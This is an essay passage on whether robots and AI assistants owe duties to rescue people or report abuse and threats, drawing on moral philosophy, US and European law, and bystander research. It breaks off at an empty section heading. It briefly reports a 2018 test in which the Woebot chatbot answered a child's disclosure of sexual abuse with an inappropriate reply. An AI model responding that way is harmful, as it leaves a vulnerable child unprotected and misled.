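Suppose the tourist's glasses detect the droop in the woman's face and alert him that she may need medical help. He can get her an ambulance with one phone call. If he asks again about the clinic's opening hours and walks on, most people will think very badly of him. He might also be committing a crime in Belgium, though he would not be in most of the United States.

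Few people doubt that he ought to make the call. Philosophers disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different conclusions about machines.

### The moral case for easy rescue

The best-known argument comes from Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, who was writing about refugees from East Bengal.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
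3. People in rich countries can prevent many such deaths by giving up things that matter far less.

Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He gives the example of a man who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a death. Singer adds that it makes no moral difference how far away the child is or how many other people could help, and he concludes that affluent people ought to give away a great deal of money.

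The usual objection is that this demands too much. Singer accepts that, in the world as it is, his principle would have people working full time to relieve suffering, and he blames ordinary standards of behaviour for making this look absurd. He also offers a weaker version of the premise, which requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry (2012) rejects the assumption, which Singer's other critics had not questioned, that saving a child dying in front of someone can require a very large sacrifice. Under Barry's principle, people ordinarily have to make only a moderate sacrifice. All these versions require the man to save the child even if it ruins his trousers.

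Judith Jarvis Thomson set a lower minimum in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). She imagined a woman whom kidnappers have connected to a violinist with failing kidneys. If he needs her for nine years, she may disconnect herself. If he needs only an hour, it would be indecent to refuse, but Thomson denied that he has a right to the hour, since it would be odd if people's rights depended on how easy they were to satisfy. Someone who meets this minimum, whom she called a "Minimally Decent Samaritan", has to phone the police about a murderer but doesn't have to fight him off.

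David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, thinks the victim does have a right to be rescued. He imagines a strong swimmer on a beach who is too lazy to save someone from drowning. A second onlooker, who can't swim, may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he helps. Miller takes this as evidence of a right, because people may not normally use threats to extract a kindness. If Miller is right, a company whose robot ignores a drowning child has wronged that child, whereas on Thomson's view the company is callous but the child had no claim to its help.

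T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when the sacrifice is slight or even moderate. Scanlon tests principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The drowning child's objection to a principle that lets people walk past is much stronger than the passer-by's objection to one that requires him to ruin his suit. What a person has already given up in earlier rescues also counts, so the principle doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice. Miller objects that it covers distant poverty as well as drowning, and so doesn't explain what is special about meeting someone in immediate danger.

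Libertarians raise a different objection, that people owe strangers only non-interference unless they have agreed to more. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), the legal scholar Richard Epstein reversed Singer's argument. If the law may force a man to save a stranger at little sacrifice to himself, he argued, it may also force him to give ten dollars to save a starving child, and it is hard to see where compulsion would stop. This objection is stronger against a broad legal duty than against a moral one. Miller answers that nearby emergencies are rare, so a duty limited to them restricts people's freedom only a little.

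Another difficulty is deciding who must help when many people can. If a dozen guests can reach the toddler at the pool, each can ask why he should be the one to do it. Singer replies that a man may not let a child drown just because others are standing around doing nothing. Miller thinks that the duty falls first on the group, which has to divide the work fairly, and that someone who has done his share may still have a humanitarian duty to make up for those who haven't. Both answers assume that the guests know about the child. If only the robot has noticed her, the guests can't divide the work until it tells them.

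### The no-duty rule and its exceptions

Common-law courts accept that people have a moral duty to help a stranger in danger, but they decline to enforce it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). John Bigan ran a strip mine with a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Joseph Yania, who ran another mine, came to discuss business, and Bigan asked him for help with a pump. Yania jumped into the trench from a bank at least 16 feet high and drowned. His widow claimed that Bigan had taunted him into jumping, failed to warn him about the trench and done nothing to save him.

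The court assumed that all of this was true and still ruled for Bigan. It reasoned that taunts don't deprive a sane adult of his free choice, although taunting a small child might count as negligence. It also said that the danger of the trench was obvious to both men, and that seeing Yania in the water gave Bigan "no legal, although a moral, obligation or duty to go to his rescue".

The rule has three main exceptions.

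The court said that someone legally responsible for putting a person in danger must help them. Drivers and robotaxi companies have closely related duties after a collision.

Some relationships also create a duty to help. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, railways and other carriers must aid their passengers, innkeepers must aid their guests, and owners of premises open to the public must aid the people who come in. A shopping centre that uses a security robot therefore already has a duty to help a customer who collapses beside the robot, regardless of any rules about robots.

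The remaining exception covers people who begin to help. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a New York department store took a sick woman to its infirmary and left her there without medical care for six hours, and she died. The court held that even if the store had owed her nothing at first, it took on a duty when it took charge of her and kept other people from helping. This exception can deter rescuers, since people who try to help and blunder risk a lawsuit they could have avoided by walking past. Linden (1971), in *Rescuers and Good Samaritans*, complained that Canadian and English law had discouraged rescue in this way and called it out of date.

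### Laws that require help

Some places have replaced the no-duty rule with a duty-to-rescue law. Vermont's is in the Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care* (2025), and Minnesota's is the first part of the Minnesota Legislature's *Good Samaritan Law* (2025). France punishes failure to help far more heavily. A ministry reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (2018) sets out the French offence. According to a circular from the Ministère de la Justice (2018), parliament had just raised the penalty for cases where the person in danger is a child under 15. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* gives the German provision.

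| Law | Who must help | Limits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, since 1968 | Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm | No danger to the helper; no interference with important duties to others; nobody else already helping | $100 fine, for wilful violations |
| Minnesota, since 1983 | Anyone at the scene of an emergency who knows that another person faces or has suffered grave physical harm | No danger to the helper or others | $300 fine |
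| France | Anyone who could help a person in peril, in person or by summoning help | No risk to the helper or others | Five years and €75,000; seven years and €100,000 if the person is under 15 |
| Germany | Anyone, in an accident or emergency where help is necessary | Help must be reasonable to expect, in particular without considerable danger or breach of other important duties | One year in prison or a fine |

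In Minnesota, reasonable help may consist of calling the police or an ambulance. French courts can require a person both to act and to call for help if the situation needs both. Neither French nor German law requires the help to succeed. According to the French ministry, a rescuer whose methods didn't work has committed no offence. A German ruling in HRR-Strafrecht, an online law journal, repeats the settled view that people owe whatever help they can give, even if it turns out to be futile.

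Sentences tend to be far below the maximum. The Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest criminal court, upheld a six-month suspended sentence for a doctor on call. In a German case, an 83-year-old man fell in a bank in Essen and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Security cameras recorded four customers passing him, and it was another 20 minutes before a fifth called an ambulance. He died a week later. Three of the four were fined €2,400 to €3,600, and the court excused the other for medical reasons. They had said they thought he was a homeless man sleeping. A medical report found that he would have died anyway, but that was no defence because the offence was failing to help.

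Good Samaritan laws address rescuers' fear of being sued. Vermont protects people who give reasonable help from civil claims unless they are grossly negligent or expect payment. Minnesota also protects only unpaid helpers. In 2018 the French ministry saw no need for special protection, but in July 2020 France passed a law that protects volunteer rescuers from civil liability unless their fault is serious or deliberate.

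### What people do without a law

Thomson's example of indecency was the 38 people who supposedly saw or heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and didn't phone the police. Later researchers found little support for that account. Wider evidence suggests that people help far more often than the story implies.

David Hyman collected American records of rescues and failures to rescue for *Rescue Without Law* (2006). He found fewer than two documented cases a year in which someone could have safely rescued a stranger and didn't. Documented rescues outnumbered these failures by about 740 to 1, and many were so dangerous that no law would have required them. By his count, about 70 times as many people died attempting a rescue as died because nobody attempted one. These ratios are probably too favourable, because a passer-by who ignores a dying man on an empty street leaves no record.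 But even if Hyman missed 90% of the failures, rescues would still outnumber them by more than 70 to 1.

For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues avoided the problem of missing records by watching security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 91% of the conflicts, at least one onlooker did something to help, such as calming an aggressor or pulling him away, and usually several did. The rate was similar in all three cities, although Cape Town is much more dangerous. The footage shows whether people intervened but not whether it did any good. Street fights are also easy to notice, so people may intervene less often when the danger is less obvious.

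Strangers who notice an emergency therefore usually respond to it. When nobody helps, it is more often because nobody noticed or because people misread what they saw, as the bank's customers said they had. The bank's cameras had a clear view of the man on the floor, but presumably nobody was watching the screens. An AI system that can see could help most in such cases, by telling people who are willing to act that someone needs help.

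### Which parts apply to a machine

All four duty-to-rescue laws excuse people from helping when it would put them in danger. A robot can't die, and making a call doesn't put it at risk, so this excuse hardly applies to it. But the call may endanger someone else. Zenor's *If You See Something, Say Something* describes a 2017 case in Albuquerque in which a man was threatening his girlfriend with a gun when emergency dispatchers called the house back. He saw the number, assaulted her and held her hostage during a long standoff. She survived with injuries. Investigators thought that Amazon's assistant Alexa had placed the original call. Recordings suggest that the woman had told it to, but Amazon disputes that the device could have made the call.

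The woman was in danger, but whoever made the call was not. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that a duty to help depends on the costs to the person being helped and to ideals, as well as to the helper. For machines, the costs to the person being helped matter most. A system that reports violence should call silently and tell the dispatcher that ringing back could endanger that person.

Sometimes the person may not want to be saved. Under a Vermont provision reproduced by FindLaw (2024), a terminally ill patient who takes a lethal dose of medication does not count as exposed to grave harm, so nobody has to intervene. A visiting nurse would probably know about the prescription, but a home robot might see only a woman losing consciousness beside an empty glass. The robot should call for help unless she has told it about her decision in advance, because letting someone die who wanted to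 live is worse than disturbing a death she chose.

A robot that stops to help may still leave its owner's laundry waiting or get a rider to the airport ten minutes late. These delays are trivial in a single emergency, but a fleet encounters emergencies regularly, so the worry that helping demands too much returns for the company that runs it. If each of the 3,067 robotaxis in the federal investigation of Waymo came across someone in serious trouble once every two years and stopped for ten minutes, the fleet would stop about four times a day and lose 42 minutes in total. At 20 trips per car per day, or some 61,000 trips across the fleet, that averages about 0.04 seconds per trip.

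The real figures could be many times higher without changing the conclusion. A person who had to stop constantly might have no life left, which is why Scanlon counts the sacrifices someone has already made. A company's rescues grow in proportion to its customers, so the burden on each customer stays about the same as the fleet grows. The delays fall on a few riders, but the company can refund them. It can also insure robots against being ruined when they reach into a pool. If a fleet of 100,000 lost ten $20,000 robots this way each year, it would cost each owner $2 a year.

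These sums leave out ambulance crews and dispatchers, whose time a machine can waste very easily. Miller notes that where danger is common, communities usually assign rescue to paid professionals such as lifeguards. Companies that run fleets should therefore mostly alert those professionals, and only when the evidence is good enough to justify taking them away from someone else.

Duty-to-rescue laws apply poorly to AI systems. In Vermont and Minnesota the duty falls on a person who "knows" of the danger, and in France on someone who deliberately refrains from helping. If a robot detects a child in the water and nobody at the company looks, it is doubtful that anyone has broken these laws. German criminal law doesn't punish companies. Good Samaritan protection may not apply either, because Vermont and Minnesota deny it to helpers who expect payment, and a company that sells a robot's services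 arguably does. A legislature could fix this by requiring makers to build in certain warnings and protecting companies from liability if they do so with reasonable care. This would also answer much of the libertarian complaint, since it would regulate a product, as smoke-alarm laws do, without forcing anyone to help.

A duty to help also requires the ability to recognise danger, which some systems clearly have. In 2005 a ten-year-old girl sank to the bottom of a public pool in Bangor, Wales, and an underwater camera system called Poseidon alerted a lifeguard, who pulled her out alive. A single rescue doesn't show how often systems detect danger, but researchers have measured this for falls. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà, Becker and colleagues tested 13 published methods for worn motion sensors on recordings of 29 real falls.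 The methods caught 57% of the falls on average, and the best caught 83%, well below what developers had reported for falls that volunteers acted out. Depending on the method, a day of monitoring three people produced between 3 and 85 false alarms. Newer systems probably do better, but a buyer should ask whether their reported rates come from real falls or acted ones.

### Whether a duty to help implies a duty to watch

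Miller's view of people's duties suggests that even if a robot must help a child it sees drowning, it need not look for drowning children. Someone who avoids beaches in case he has to save a swimmer is "something of a moral louse" but breaches no duty to the swimmers he might have saved. A man who sees a swimmer in trouble and handcuffs himself to a tree to avoid helping does breach such a duty.

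Software that stops looking at the garden after it has spotted the toddler is like the man with the handcuffs. A filter that an engineer wrote a year earlier, to discard everything outside the laundry basket, looks more like staying away from the beach. But the robot's maker has a weaker excuse than the man who stays away, because he gives up swimming, while the maker keeps all the benefits of having its machine around people. It sells a robot that spends all day among them and collects images of them to find its way around, but does not check whether any of them is dying.

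Makers therefore have a limited duty to have a system check for obvious emergencies in whatever it already senses for its own task, if it can do this reliably and without keeping more data. They have no duty to add cameras, point the robot at the garden every few minutes or record the neighbours in case one of them falls. Such a duty would justify nearly unlimited surveillance, and the people being watched would lose their privacy. The owner may also switch the robot off at night, since he has no duty to stay awake and keep watch himself.

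Some deployers owe more because they have a relationship with the people on camera. Lotte Meurkens, who wrote Maastricht University's account of the Essen case, asks whether the bank itself could have been liable. Its customers came in on its invitation, and its cameras were already running. Software that flags a person lying on the floor for more than a minute would have been a modest addition, and it would not have needed to identify him. A swimming pool that replaces a lifeguard with a drowning detector has the strictest duty to watch, because it has removed the person who used to do it.

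A common worry is that such duties reward ignorance. If a company is liable for what its system notices, its lawyers may prefer a system that notices less. Laws that depend on knowledge do have this weakness, so the duty should depend on what the system could easily have recognised from the data it had.

### The help button in Huntington Park

In 2019 Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out at a park in Huntington Park, California. She ran to the police department's new patrol robot, a Knightscope machine marked "POLICE", and pressed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way. She pressed the button several more times, but no police came, and a friend called 911. NBC News reported that the robot rolled on through the park, humming and reminding visitors to keep the park clean, while a woman bled from a cut on her head. The police chief said that the robot was on trial and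 that its button didn't yet connect to his department, and the calls went to Knightscope instead.

The robot hadn't caused the fight, and under the no-duty rule a machine without a button could have rolled past. But the button signaled that help was available there. Anyone who believed this would lose time pressing it when they could have been making a phone call, and a person with no phone might have stood there waiting. Under the *Restatement*, someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for carelessness if a victim is harmed by relying on that undertaking. A court would have to decide whether a button amounts to an undertaking. Morally, the button is a promise of help, and the word "POLICE" made that promise more convincing.

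*Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983) supports the same conclusion. A man ran into a California bar and asked to use the phone because someone across the road was threatening a customer. The bartender refused to call the police or let him call, and the customer died soon afterwards. The appeal court held that the bar might be liable. The bartender didn't have to rescue anybody, but he could not obstruct someone who was trying to. A button that doesn't work also obstructs rescuers, less deliberately but perhaps more effectively, because nobody realises at first that they need to look for another phone.

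Offering a button placed only a very small burden on the city, even if it might seem unfair that cities without one have no such duty. The department could have connected the button before the robot went on patrol or taped over it until then. A sign that read "not in service, call 911" would have been enough.

### Whether people leave it to the machine

A working robot might also do harm if its presence makes people relax. The classic evidence is an experiment in John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

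This is compatible with the security-camera findings, in which somebody was more likely to intervene when there were more onlookers. The victim doesn't care which person helps. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, and act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for a single person who thinks he is alone.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test for a robot. Suppose a lone passer-by helps with probability 0.85, but only 0.62 if he thinks a robot is handling the emergency. If the robot summons help with probability *r*, the victim gets help with probability 1 − 0.38(1 − *r*), which exceeds 0.85 only if *r* is above about 0.61. A less reliable robot makes the victim less likely to get help than if there were no robot, even though it sometimes saves people. The best fall detector in Bagalà and colleagues' comparison would have passed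 this test, but the average one would have failed.

The figure of 0.62 is the weak point because it comes from students who thought another human was listening, and robots may have a smaller effect. In *Attribution of Intentional Agency towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency* (2020), Ciardo and colleagues had people stop a balloon on a screen before it burst. Participants felt less in control of the outcome when a small robot could also stop it, but not when the other player was a mechanical air pump. This suggests that people hand over responsibility more readily to machines that seem to have a mind of their own, although losing a few points in a game is very different from watching someone collapse. Makers of home and patrol robots usually want their machines to seem that way.

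First-aid instructors teach people to point at one person in a crowd and tell that person to call an ambulance, because a general appeal lets everyone assume someone else will do it. A robot can do the same, telling one person "I have called an ambulance, and it needs someone to wave it in at the gate", or "I can't make calls, so please phone now". A robot that can't tell whether an emergency is real can ask the nearest person to check. If nobody answers, the robot is probably alone with the victim and should make the call itself.

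## Reporting suspected abuse and threats

Reporting abuse is harder for a robot than calling an ambulance, which nearly everyone involved is glad of. Suppose a man lives alone with his six-year-old son and owns a laundry robot. While the robot puts shirts away, its camera shows bruises on the boy's upper arms. A week later the boy has new bruises on his back, and one evening the robot's microphones pick up shouting in the next room, a slap and then crying. Nobody needs an ambulance, and the father, whom the report would be about, is the only user who could tell the robot to make it.

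A mistaken abuse report can do more harm than a mistaken ambulance call, which wastes an hour of a crew's time. An investigator may come to the boy's school to ask whether his father hits him, and in the worst case an agency takes him away from a parent who did nothing. But if the suspicion is right and nobody reports it, the beatings will probably go on.

### Mandated reporters

Most American states require people in certain professions, known as mandated reporters, to report suspected abuse or neglect. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues described "battered-child syndrome" in a medical journal, and by 1967 every state had some kind of reporting law, as Meier (2020) recounts in *When Am I My Brother's Keeper*. The early laws mostly covered doctors and other health workers. About 46 states now list professions that must report, usually including nurses, teachers, social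 workers, police officers and therapists, according to *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal summary of state laws by the Children's Bureau.

Mandated reporters typically must report when, in their official capacity, they suspect or have reason to believe that someone has abused or neglected a child. They don't need proof. Many states call this standard "reasonable suspicion", and people disagree widely about what it means. For *Reasonable Suspicion* (2005), Benjamin Levi and Georgia Brown asked 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania how probable abuse had to be before they reasonably suspected it. About a third gave figures between 10% and 35%, while 15% required at least 75%. Doctors can work with a vague standard, but an engineer has to choose a threshold for a robot because the law doesn't supply one.

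The laws encourage reporting through penalties and protections. Failure to report is a misdemeanour in most states, and in California it can lead to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. People who report in good faith are immune from lawsuits even if they were wrong, much as Good Samaritan laws protect rescuers. Most states also keep the reporter's name from the alleged abuser, and 12 forbid employers to stop or discourage an employee from reporting.

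Anyone may report suspected abuse in every state, and about 17 states require everyone who suspects it to report it, whatever their job. Meier supports these laws because an abused child may rarely meet a mandated reporter. The boy's teacher might notice the bruises, but a toddler who doesn't go to nursery may have contact only with the family and any machines they own.

A robot is almost certainly not a "person" under these laws, but its maker's employees are. If an employee in Texas, one of the 17 states, reviews a clip from the robot and suspects that the father is beating his son, she probably has to report it herself. A contractor in Nairobi who reviews the same clip has no such duty under American law. Companies that send footage abroad for review may therefore be sending it to people with no duty to act on what they see.

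### People who see abuse in the course of other work

A laundry robot is more like people who come across abuse while doing something else than like teachers and doctors, who have a responsibility for children that it lacks.

Staff at shops that developed film saw their customers' pictures. The Children's Bureau counts 12 states that list commercial photo processors as mandated reporters and six that list computer technicians. Photo processors must report pictures of a child engaged in a sexual act in nine states, and computer technicians have a similar duty in five states.

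Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. Under the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*, they must report it "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge". The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, requires providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year. According to Thorn's *The REPORT Act explained*, providers must now also report apparent child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and they face higher penalties if they don't.

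The statute doesn't require a provider to search for any of this, but many companies do. In a November 2026 post, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting such material. A company that stores a home robot's video in the cloud is probably a provider under this law, so if an employee finds a sexual image of a child in the footage, the company has to report it.

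These precedents support a duty to report what is plain from a single scene, but they give little support to a duty to build up a case. A sexual image of a child is itself evidence of a crime, and the person who finds it rarely has to guess what happened. (Software has still flagged innocent pictures, such as a father's photographs of his son for a doctor.) A bruise is less clear evidence because boys also get bruises from bicycles, furniture and one another. The photo processor also handed the pictures back and forgot most of them. To notice a pattern of bruises, the robot would have to keep a record of the boy's body for weeks, and a duty to help can't justify that kind of surveillance.

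### The duty to warn

Threats raise the same problem before anyone is hurt. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

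Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the person, telling the police or taking other steps the situation calls for. The court reasoned that although strangers have no such duty, a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough to create one toward the patient's potential victim.

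Justice William Clark objected in dissent that patients who can't rely on confidentiality will avoid treatment or hold back, and that more people will die because treatment fails. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with different duty-to-warn rules and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. This is one study, and states differ in many other ways, but total homicides are the right outcome to measure, because a rule that saves the people therapists warn may still lead to more deaths if it keeps other patients from seeking treatment or speaking openly.

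Many states have since written narrower rules. According to a summary Zenor quotes, these rules typically require some combination of an explicit threat, an imminent risk of serious physical harm and a clearly identifiable victim.

| Who has the duty | What triggers it | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated reporters | Reason to suspect abuse or neglect | A child-protection agency or the police |
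| Photo processors, in nine states | A picture of a child in a sexual act | The authorities that receive other abuse reports |
| Online providers | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, trafficking or enticement | The CyberTipline |
| Therapists, in many states | A serious threat to an identifiable person | The intended victim, the police or both |

A man who asks his smart glasses which exit the woman in the green coat took has made no threat, so even a therapist who heard him would have no duty to warn her. If he says he is going to kill her, every condition for that duty is met except a relationship like the one between therapist and patient. Makers of AI companions may find it hard to deny such a relationship, since they encourage people to confide in their products, but the makers of a translation tool could deny it much more easily.

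### Zenor's argument

Zenor's 2021 article is the fullest treatment of whether an AI in the home can have a duty to report.

1. Most people have no legal duty to report harm. The law puts that duty on those with a special relationship to someone.
2. A robot that a health-care facility supplies as a counsellor would have such a relationship. Its conversations would be privileged, as a therapist's are, and it would have to report a danger to the patient or others.
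3. An ordinary commercial assistant has no such relationship, so it has no duty except where the law binds everyone. There, the company is more likely to be liable than the robot.
4. A company can still take on a duty through its terms of service, and a court might find that it owed a duty of care.
5. States made photo developers report, and a home AI is more likely to come across abuse than they were, so it should report too.

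He adds that privacy law wouldn't prevent the reporting, because people who knowingly bring such a machine into their home accept the risk that it will report them, as they do with a roommate. He says companies should tell users about the reporting, and suggests that letting users opt in would be the most practical scheme for a company worried about liability.

The fourth step matters most in practice, because a company that advertises a robot as a guardian for children will find it hard to deny that it owes them something. The fifth step shows that the law may give reporting duties to businesses with no other tie to the child, but it doesn't fully support Zenor's argument. Film developers had to report pictures that left little room for doubt, while his examples include depression, addiction and shouting, which are more ambiguous.

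The opt-in scheme fails in the most important case, when the user is the abuser. A father who beats his son won't turn on a function that could report him. Even if he did, his consent would resolve little of the privacy problem, because the report would contain intimate facts about his son, who hasn't consented.

Zenor opens with the Albuquerque case, in which it remains disputed whether Alexa called the police. He thinks that when the man asked whether his girlfriend had called them, the device probably mistook his question for a command. But on any account, Alexa did not recognise violence and decide to report it. At most, the case shows that a voice-controlled phone can help someone who can't reach an ordinary one. Any maker could offer that without claiming its product can recognise abuse.

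Zenor is more cautious than his title suggests. He lists the ways a report can go wrong, suggests that a system might warn the victim before reporting, and concludes that the law should still protect privacy in the home. Warning the victim first works well for an adult who doesn't know that her partner is tracking her through the house's cameras, but it is useless for a six-year-old whose father hits him, because the child already knows about the abuse.

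### When the account holder is the suspect

The designers of most products assume that parents speak for their children. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes parental controls for teenagers who use ChatGPT. Parents can't read the conversations by default, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm. This is sensible for most families, since a parent is the person most able to help right away.

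Alerting a parent can go badly wrong if the teenager wants to die because of what that parent is doing, since the alert would tell the abuser that the victim has started to talk. Parents are the perpetrators in roughly three-quarters of the cases that American child-protection agencies confirm, so a company that handles abuse can't treat this situation as rare. OpenAI mentions emergency responders as another possible recipient, and it could alert them instead whenever the conversation gives any hint that the problem is at home.

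A teacher who suspects a father of abuse can call the state's hotline without his permission. The robot's maker should likewise be able to report the owner without asking him. Once the owner is the suspect, he should lose control over the report, including any setting that notifies him of alerts or lets him delete the clip. This is consistent with ordinary loyalty to a customer, because no decent contractor would help a client hide evidence that he had beaten a child.

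A harder problem is that the father will know who told. States hide the reporter's name because abusers retaliate, but if nobody else was in the house, he will suspect the robot. He can't hurt the robot, but he could take revenge on the boy. Whoever makes the report should therefore tell the agency that the evidence came from a machine in the home, so that the investigator can see the boy before his father learns of the report.

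Parents can also use a robot against each other. In a custody dispute, a mother could coach her son to tell the robot that his father hits him, or she could stage a scene for its camera. Teachers hear false stories too, but they know the family, and lawyers can cross-examine them. A robot that reports automatically would be easier to fool, and its report might look more objective than it is.

### Children who confide in machines

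Suppose the boy tells the robot himself. "Daddy hurts me," he says, "but it's a secret."

Experiments suggest that children will say such things to robots. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (2013), Luke Wood and colleagues had 21 children aged seven to nine talk to both a small humanoid robot and a person, and the children gave similar answers to each. In *Using Robots to Interview Children About Bullying* (2016), Cindy Bethel and colleagues interviewed 60 children aged eight to twelve. Those who spoke to a robot were significantly more likely than those who spoke to a person to report that other pupils got teased about their looks.

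In the most relevant study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had a Nao robot, about 60 cm tall, give wellbeing questionnaires to 28 children aged eight to thirteen. The children and their parents also filled in questionnaires without the robot. Children who might have had problems gave more negative answers to the robot than they or their parents gave on the other questionnaires, which suggests that some of them told the robot things they had otherwise held back.

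These studies make it foreseeable that children will confide in a robot, so a company that sells robots to families should decide beforehand what will happen when one does. The studies were small, the families were willing, and none included questions about abuse. They don't show that robots uncover secrets that a trained interviewer would miss.

In 2018 the BBC tested two mental-health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa. A health authority in England had recommended Wysa for young people. When a reporter posing as a 12-year-old told Woebot that she was being forced to have sex, it replied that this showed how much she cared about connection. Today's models would rarely make such a crude mistake, but even a good reply won't protect the child if nobody else learns what she said.

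Child-protection charities tell adults to listen, to tell the child that it isn't his fault, not to promise secrecy and to report quickly. A machine can do most of this easily. It should also avoid leading questions such as "Did he hit you with a belt?", because young children pick up suggestions and a defence lawyer can later argue that the robot planted the story. Secrecy is the main difficulty with toys, because makers like to present them as friends. If a doll invites secrets and a child tells it about abuse, it deceives him by passing this on or leaves him alone with his abuser by keeping it secret. The maker can avoid both by never having the toy offer to keep a secret.

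The child can also make the report. Stop It Now's *Who is Required to Report* notes that some children and teenagers have contacted the authorities about their own abuse or a sibling's. A robot could offer to connect the boy to a children's helpline, where a trained person would talk to him. If he accepts, he is asking for help himself, which removes much of the objection to a machine reporting on its own initiative. But a frightened six-year-old will often say no, and his refusal isn't enough reason not to report, just as it wouldn't be if he had told his teacher.

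### Trust, policing and false reports

One objection is that people won't be honest around a machine that might report them. Al-Sibai reported for *Futurism* that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats to the police. Some of that anger deserves little sympathy, since nobody has a right to plan an assault in confidence. But a father ashamed of having slapped his son once might want to ask the robot how to stop losing his temper. If he thinks it will report him, he won't ask, and the boy will be worse off. Justice Clark made this argument about patients, and it applies to anyone who might seek help.

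The best reply to the objection that reporting discourages users from asking for help is to keep reporting narrow and publish the rules. Most people can still ask for help if they know that a company reports serious violence against a child but not a confession of bad temper. The objection also considers only the user's trust. A child who lives in the house would have little reason to trust a robot that watched him being hurt and did nothing.

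The second objection is that the machine would become a surveillance tool for the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private parties. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had taken from a man's office. Under this private-search doctrine, police who would need a warrant to put a camera in the father's living room may use what his robot's maker sends them unasked. Zenor points out that officers who then enter because of an emergency may also act on anything in plain view, such as drugs, so a health problem can lead to a prosecution.

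The Fourth Amendment applies to a private search if the government compels or steers it, because the searcher becomes the government's agent. A law that required home robots to look for crimes might therefore make their evidence inadmissible. Courts that treat company scans as private searches have relied on the fact that providers are free not to scan. This gives legislators a practical reason to require companies to report only what they already know. But such a requirement wouldn't protect people from a company that chooses to search. Limiting what companies may report would protect people better, and reports of abuse within a family could go first to a child-protection agency, although those agencies also have considerable power.

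Over-reporting is the objection with the most evidence behind it. Meier cites a history of child protection that counts some 60,000 reported cases in 1974, more than a million in 1980 and about three million in 2000. Los Angeles County attributes 82% of its hotline reports to mandated reporters and describes the vast majority of their allegations as unsubstantiated. It calls the current model "deeply misguided" because unnecessary reports take workers' time away from endangered children, and families stop trusting the schools and clinics that could help them.

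Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37.4% of American children, and 53% of Black children, go through a child-protection investigation before they turn 18. Christopher Wildeman and colleagues had earlier estimated that agencies confirm maltreatment for 12.5% of children. The two studies used data from different years, but together they suggest that about two-thirds of investigated children never have a confirmed case.

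Universal reporting laws don't seem to help much. Grace Ho and colleagues compared states with and without them in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (2017) and concluded that such laws may not be the way to protect physically abused children better. A reporting robot in every home would resemble a universal law, except that it would have none of a neighbour's reluctance to phone and accuse someone she knows, and could send a thousand reports as easily as one.

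Defenders of reporting answer that an unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily false, since the agency may have lacked evidence. Brett Drake and colleagues found in *Substantiation and Recidivism* (2003) that families in Missouri came back to the agency's attention at similar rates whether or not it had substantiated the first report. A robot could also offer better evidence. A teacher who sees a bruise has to guess what caused it, while the robot may have recorded the blow. This reply works well for the slap that the robot clearly saw, but poorly for the bruises and the noises through a wall.

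LA County also complains that reporters come to believe a report is the only way to help a struggling family. A machine can help in other ways. If the robot finds a child alone at dinner time with an empty fridge, the parent may be working late and short of money. Telling her about a food bank or after-school care will usually do more good than calling the hotline.

### What AI companies do now

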